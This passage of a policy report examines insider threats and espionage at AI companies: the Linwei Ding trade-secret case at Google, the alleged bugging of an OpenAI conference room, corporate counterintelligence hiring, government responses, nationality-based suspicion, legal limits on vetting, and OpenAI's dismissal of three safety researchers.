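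Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched Ding's home early the next morning, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing. They interviewed him without reading him his rights, so the judge kept the interview out of the trial.

### The verdict and its partial reversal

On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious crime because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

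Days later, FDD (2026) wrote that the verdict might be a turning point and called for more such investigations. It also warned that prosecutors often struggle to prove an intent to benefit Beijing. This case confirmed the warning on August 20, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the rest (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

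The evidence about China came mainly from late 2023. By then, Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, and his prospective customers included state-owned companies. But he had uploaded the secrets earlier, and Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files in spring 2023. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found only that Ding later developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

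On this reasoning, someone who steals first and looks for a buyer later may not be guilty of economic espionage, even if the eventual buyer is a state. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

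Ding's lawyers had argued that he never used, shared or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes their closing argument). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. Before sentencing, the defense asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

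On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The restitution is only slightly more than a year's pay in the job Rongshu had offered him. Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the sentence may do little to deter other engineers who get tempting offers. A felony conviction could still end Ding's right to live in the United States, which may be the heavier penalty.

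In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, which did not require proof of his intent beyond reasonable doubt. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) counts five Chinese entities. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The recording device at OpenAI

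In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI, with secretly recording conversations at its San Francisco offices. They allege that he hid a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room used by executives, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications.

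Prosecutors have not charged him with working for a foreign government, but they have emphasized his links to one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that they claim an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family messaged him often in 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a new AI project in his home country. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held on October 19 because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

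Five weeks later, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The defense argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. They then asked a judge to revoke the bond, while his lawyer said he was complying fully with its conditions (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)).

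The messages about a job prove little by themselves, because many governments are trying to hire AI engineers and wanting to return home isn't a crime. But if prosecutors are right about the device, the motive hardly matters to OpenAI's security team, since recordings of executives would be valuable to a foreign state, a competitor or an investor.

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) quote researchers who saw the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. That advice fits Ding's case better than the OpenAI case. Stricter limits on the intranet would have left Ding with less to copy, but a recorder picks up nearby conversations no matter who planted it or which files that person can open. Companies need to restrict entry to important rooms and search them regularly for recorders. Executives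 could also hold their most sensitive conversations in a room that few employees can enter.

### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies had started hiring for counterintelligence well before the OpenAI case. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. Some companies were paying former intelligence officers $500,000. Part of the increase may reflect Anthropic's growth, but few companies of any size hire dozens of people for counterintelligence.

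Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies for such "internal risk" roles, according to Constantin, who cites a Financial Times investigation. It also set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan came out, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security.

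The companies also divided up their offices. Meta put its superintelligence lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI uses turnstiles and tented areas, and has different access rules for its private and public meeting rooms. These barriers limit how much one corrupt employee can learn, but make collaboration somewhat harder.

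In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. A background check done before hiring cannot detect later threats, so companies also need ways for employees to get help if someone blackmails them or threatens their relatives abroad.

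Companies also gave staff advice about their private lives. IANS reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued guidance in 2026 that advised staff, among other things, to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would be unfair to those men and wouldn't protect anyone from an approach at home.

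One such approach took place at a gym in New York. An engineer in Google's AI division told the Times that a woman there claimed to come from a small town near the one where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something was wrong and reported her. Google's security team later told him that she was most likely a spy. A member of the team estimated that the number of suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year, though some of the increase may be because employees had become more alert.

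The engineer's report required almost nothing of Google and came before any harm occurred. The intern who swiped Ding's badge saw nothing odd in it, because colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring people to come to the office. A company that explained why badges matter might have learned about Ding from the intern.

### What the government did

After Ding's conviction, the FBI promised to keep working closely with the private sector, and the head of its San Francisco office praised its partnership with Google. The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 later offered willing companies help with vetting. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026), military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives said the help was often one-sided.

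The government has the most information about companies that do classified work, because they must report suspicious contacts. According to IANS, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees these companies, identified roughly 2,900 attempts by foreigners to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in the agency's previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to about 22,000. These figures cover defense contractors and universities as a whole. There is no comparable count for AI developers, and an agency can hardly judge whether spying on them is getting worse if they don't have to report it.

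Prosecution became harder to coordinate. In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments had set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from illegally obtaining sensitive American technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* linked Ding's indictment to the strike force, which had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. On December 2, 2026, the New York Times reported, citing six people, that the Trump administration had disbanded the strike force.

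The administration gave no clear reason for the decision. A White House official told the Times that it had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, but did not name a replacement. In its defense, the administration saw Ding's case through to a conviction and sanctioned his business network, and ordinary prosecutors and FBI agents can bring such cases without a strike force.

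The strike force was still useful because it brought together Justice Department lawyers, who know how to try a theft case, and Commerce Department officials, who know which technologies are controlled and which foreign companies have evaded the rules before. A case over a stolen chip design may require both kinds of knowledge, and the two departments now have to arrange their cooperation in some other way.

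On November 5, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. Its purpose is to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. This could include someone misusing a stolen model, but it is a different job from catching the employee who stole it. (The White House's own AI task force has a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Force.)

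### The Nvidia affair

*Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario, set in November 2026, in which the chief executive of a US chipmaker resigns over an alleged affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for China's Ministry of State Security. The board later reinstates him at the president's request.

IANS identifies the woman as Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. Three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", and Jensen Huang told House leaders in writing that he did not believe she was a spy. The published accounts do not establish that she was one or that Nvidia lost any secrets.

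Even so, the allegations point to a gap in company security. A chief executive has wide access to a company's secrets, and the security staff who might question his contacts ultimately work for him. A security chief who could report directly to the board would be better placed to raise such questions. Gonawela (2026) argues in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* that for companies at the center of US-China competition, protecting executives and planning for their sudden departure are now matters of national security.

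The government's role is also unclear. A counterintelligence expert, in an article in The Conversation cited by Marketplace, wondered why the FBI and CIA had not stopped the relationship. If officials suspected her early, a warning to Nvidia's board would have been the kind of help the Action Plan called for.

### Suspicion by nationality

Most of the public warnings concern China, but the Times found that Russia, Persian Gulf states and competitors were also targeting tech companies. A company that responded to the warnings by investigating every employee with family in China would miss anyone working for the others. It would also put many innocent people under suspicion. If 1,000 of its 5,000 employees had family in China and two of those 1,000 were spies, 998 of the people it investigated would be innocent.

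Ding's conduct gave Google much better reasons for suspicion than his birthplace did. He uploaded files in bulk, hid a second job and had someone else swipe his badge. A company can look for such behavior in every employee, whatever their nationality.

In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, which led to a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. In one case described by AIP, which publishes science policy news, prosecutors accused the engineer Anming Hu of hiding ties to a Chinese university from NASA, and a judge acquitted him in 2021. Critics said the department was pursuing people who had at worst broken administrative rules, and the Biden administration ended the program in 2022.

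Ding's case raised a similar concern, even though the evidence that he stole was strong. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He still let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The prosecutors told the jury that starting a company in China, or wanting China to succeed, was not a crime.

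Suspicion can also drive away people the United States needs. One of Ding's employees compared him to Qian Xuesen, who studied and worked in America before officials accused him of being a communist in the 1950s and revoked his security clearance. Qian left for China and helped build its first satellite and long-range missiles. Foreign governments now openly try to recruit AI engineers, as the messages in Alfozan's case suggest, and an engineer who feels distrusted in California has more reason to accept an offer.

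### Legal limits on private vetting

Companies have far less legal power over their employees than intelligence agencies do. The agencies routinely use lie detector tests, for example, but a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from requiring them. Federal law also generally prohibits discrimination by national origin and limits when employers can favor citizens over permanent residents and refugees.

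Exceptions apply when a law, executive order or government contract requires a particular standard, as for jobs that need a security clearance. But neither the Action Plan nor NSPM-11 sets such a standard for commercial AI work. A company that refused to hire Chinese-born researchers for its main training team would probably have to defend itself without the government's support. The defense act's framework for AI suppliers might eventually change this for some military work.

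Employers can usually log what happens on work computers, but listening to conversations is legally much riskier. California generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, so a company that secretly bugged its own meeting rooms to look for spies could break the law.

A company also cannot own everything its engineers know. When Rongshu's chairman asked about confidentiality in 2022, Ding answered that the rules covered Google's documents but not a person's knowledge after leaving the job. Ding went on to break those rules, but his distinction is roughly right. Engineers in California are mostly free to join a competitor and use their general skills there, and many Silicon Valley companies began this way. Strict insider controls can therefore protect files and specific secrets much better than they protect experience.

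### Dissent and the dismissals at OpenAI

Software that detects an employee sending files to a foreign company may also detect one sending them to a journalist, a regulator or an outside safety tester. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

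The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

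Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since details of an unreleased model can be sensitive even when shared with a trusted evaluator. But even if OpenAI was right, a researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may decide to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw.

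This would hurt security as well as safety, because catching insiders depends on employees being willing to talk to the security team. Someone who has opened a suspicious attachment or told a stranger too much is more likely to admit it if he doesn't expect to be fired. Companies could reduce the conflict by writing down which outside evaluators and officials staff may talk to and what staff may tell them. They could also have someone outside the security team review any dismissal that involves a safety complaint.

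### How far companies should go

Eichensehr and Deeks want Congress to find out whether other important companies are at risk of espionage without knowing it, and to push those companies and the government to improve their defenses. Ding's case supports their argument. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on its insider threat was "horrific".

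The damage in Ding's case may have been small. An expert witness for the defense thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 alleged trade secrets, and several Chinese investors turned down Ding's business plans. But Ding was a careless amateur who promoted himself on stage, and he still went undetected for 19 months. A trained spy who kept quiet would probably do better, and Google might never have found out.

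Companies cannot guard against insider threats alone, because they usually can't tell whether a friendly stranger at the gym works for a foreign intelligence service. Executives who call the government's help one-sided presumably want it to share more of this information in return for what they provide.

Companies may also resist the oversight that could come with government help. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told Marketplace that some frontier developers might not want the kind of governance that applies to traditional defense companies. Their reluctance is understandable, because defense rules could limit whom they hire and slow their research. But a basic insider threat program doesn't need those rules. It could require two people to approve access to the most valuable files, compare badge records with laptop locations, and give employees a safe way to report suspicious approaches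 from outsiders. Google had the badge and laptop data in 2023, and comparing them would have exposed Ding's trip to China while he was still there.
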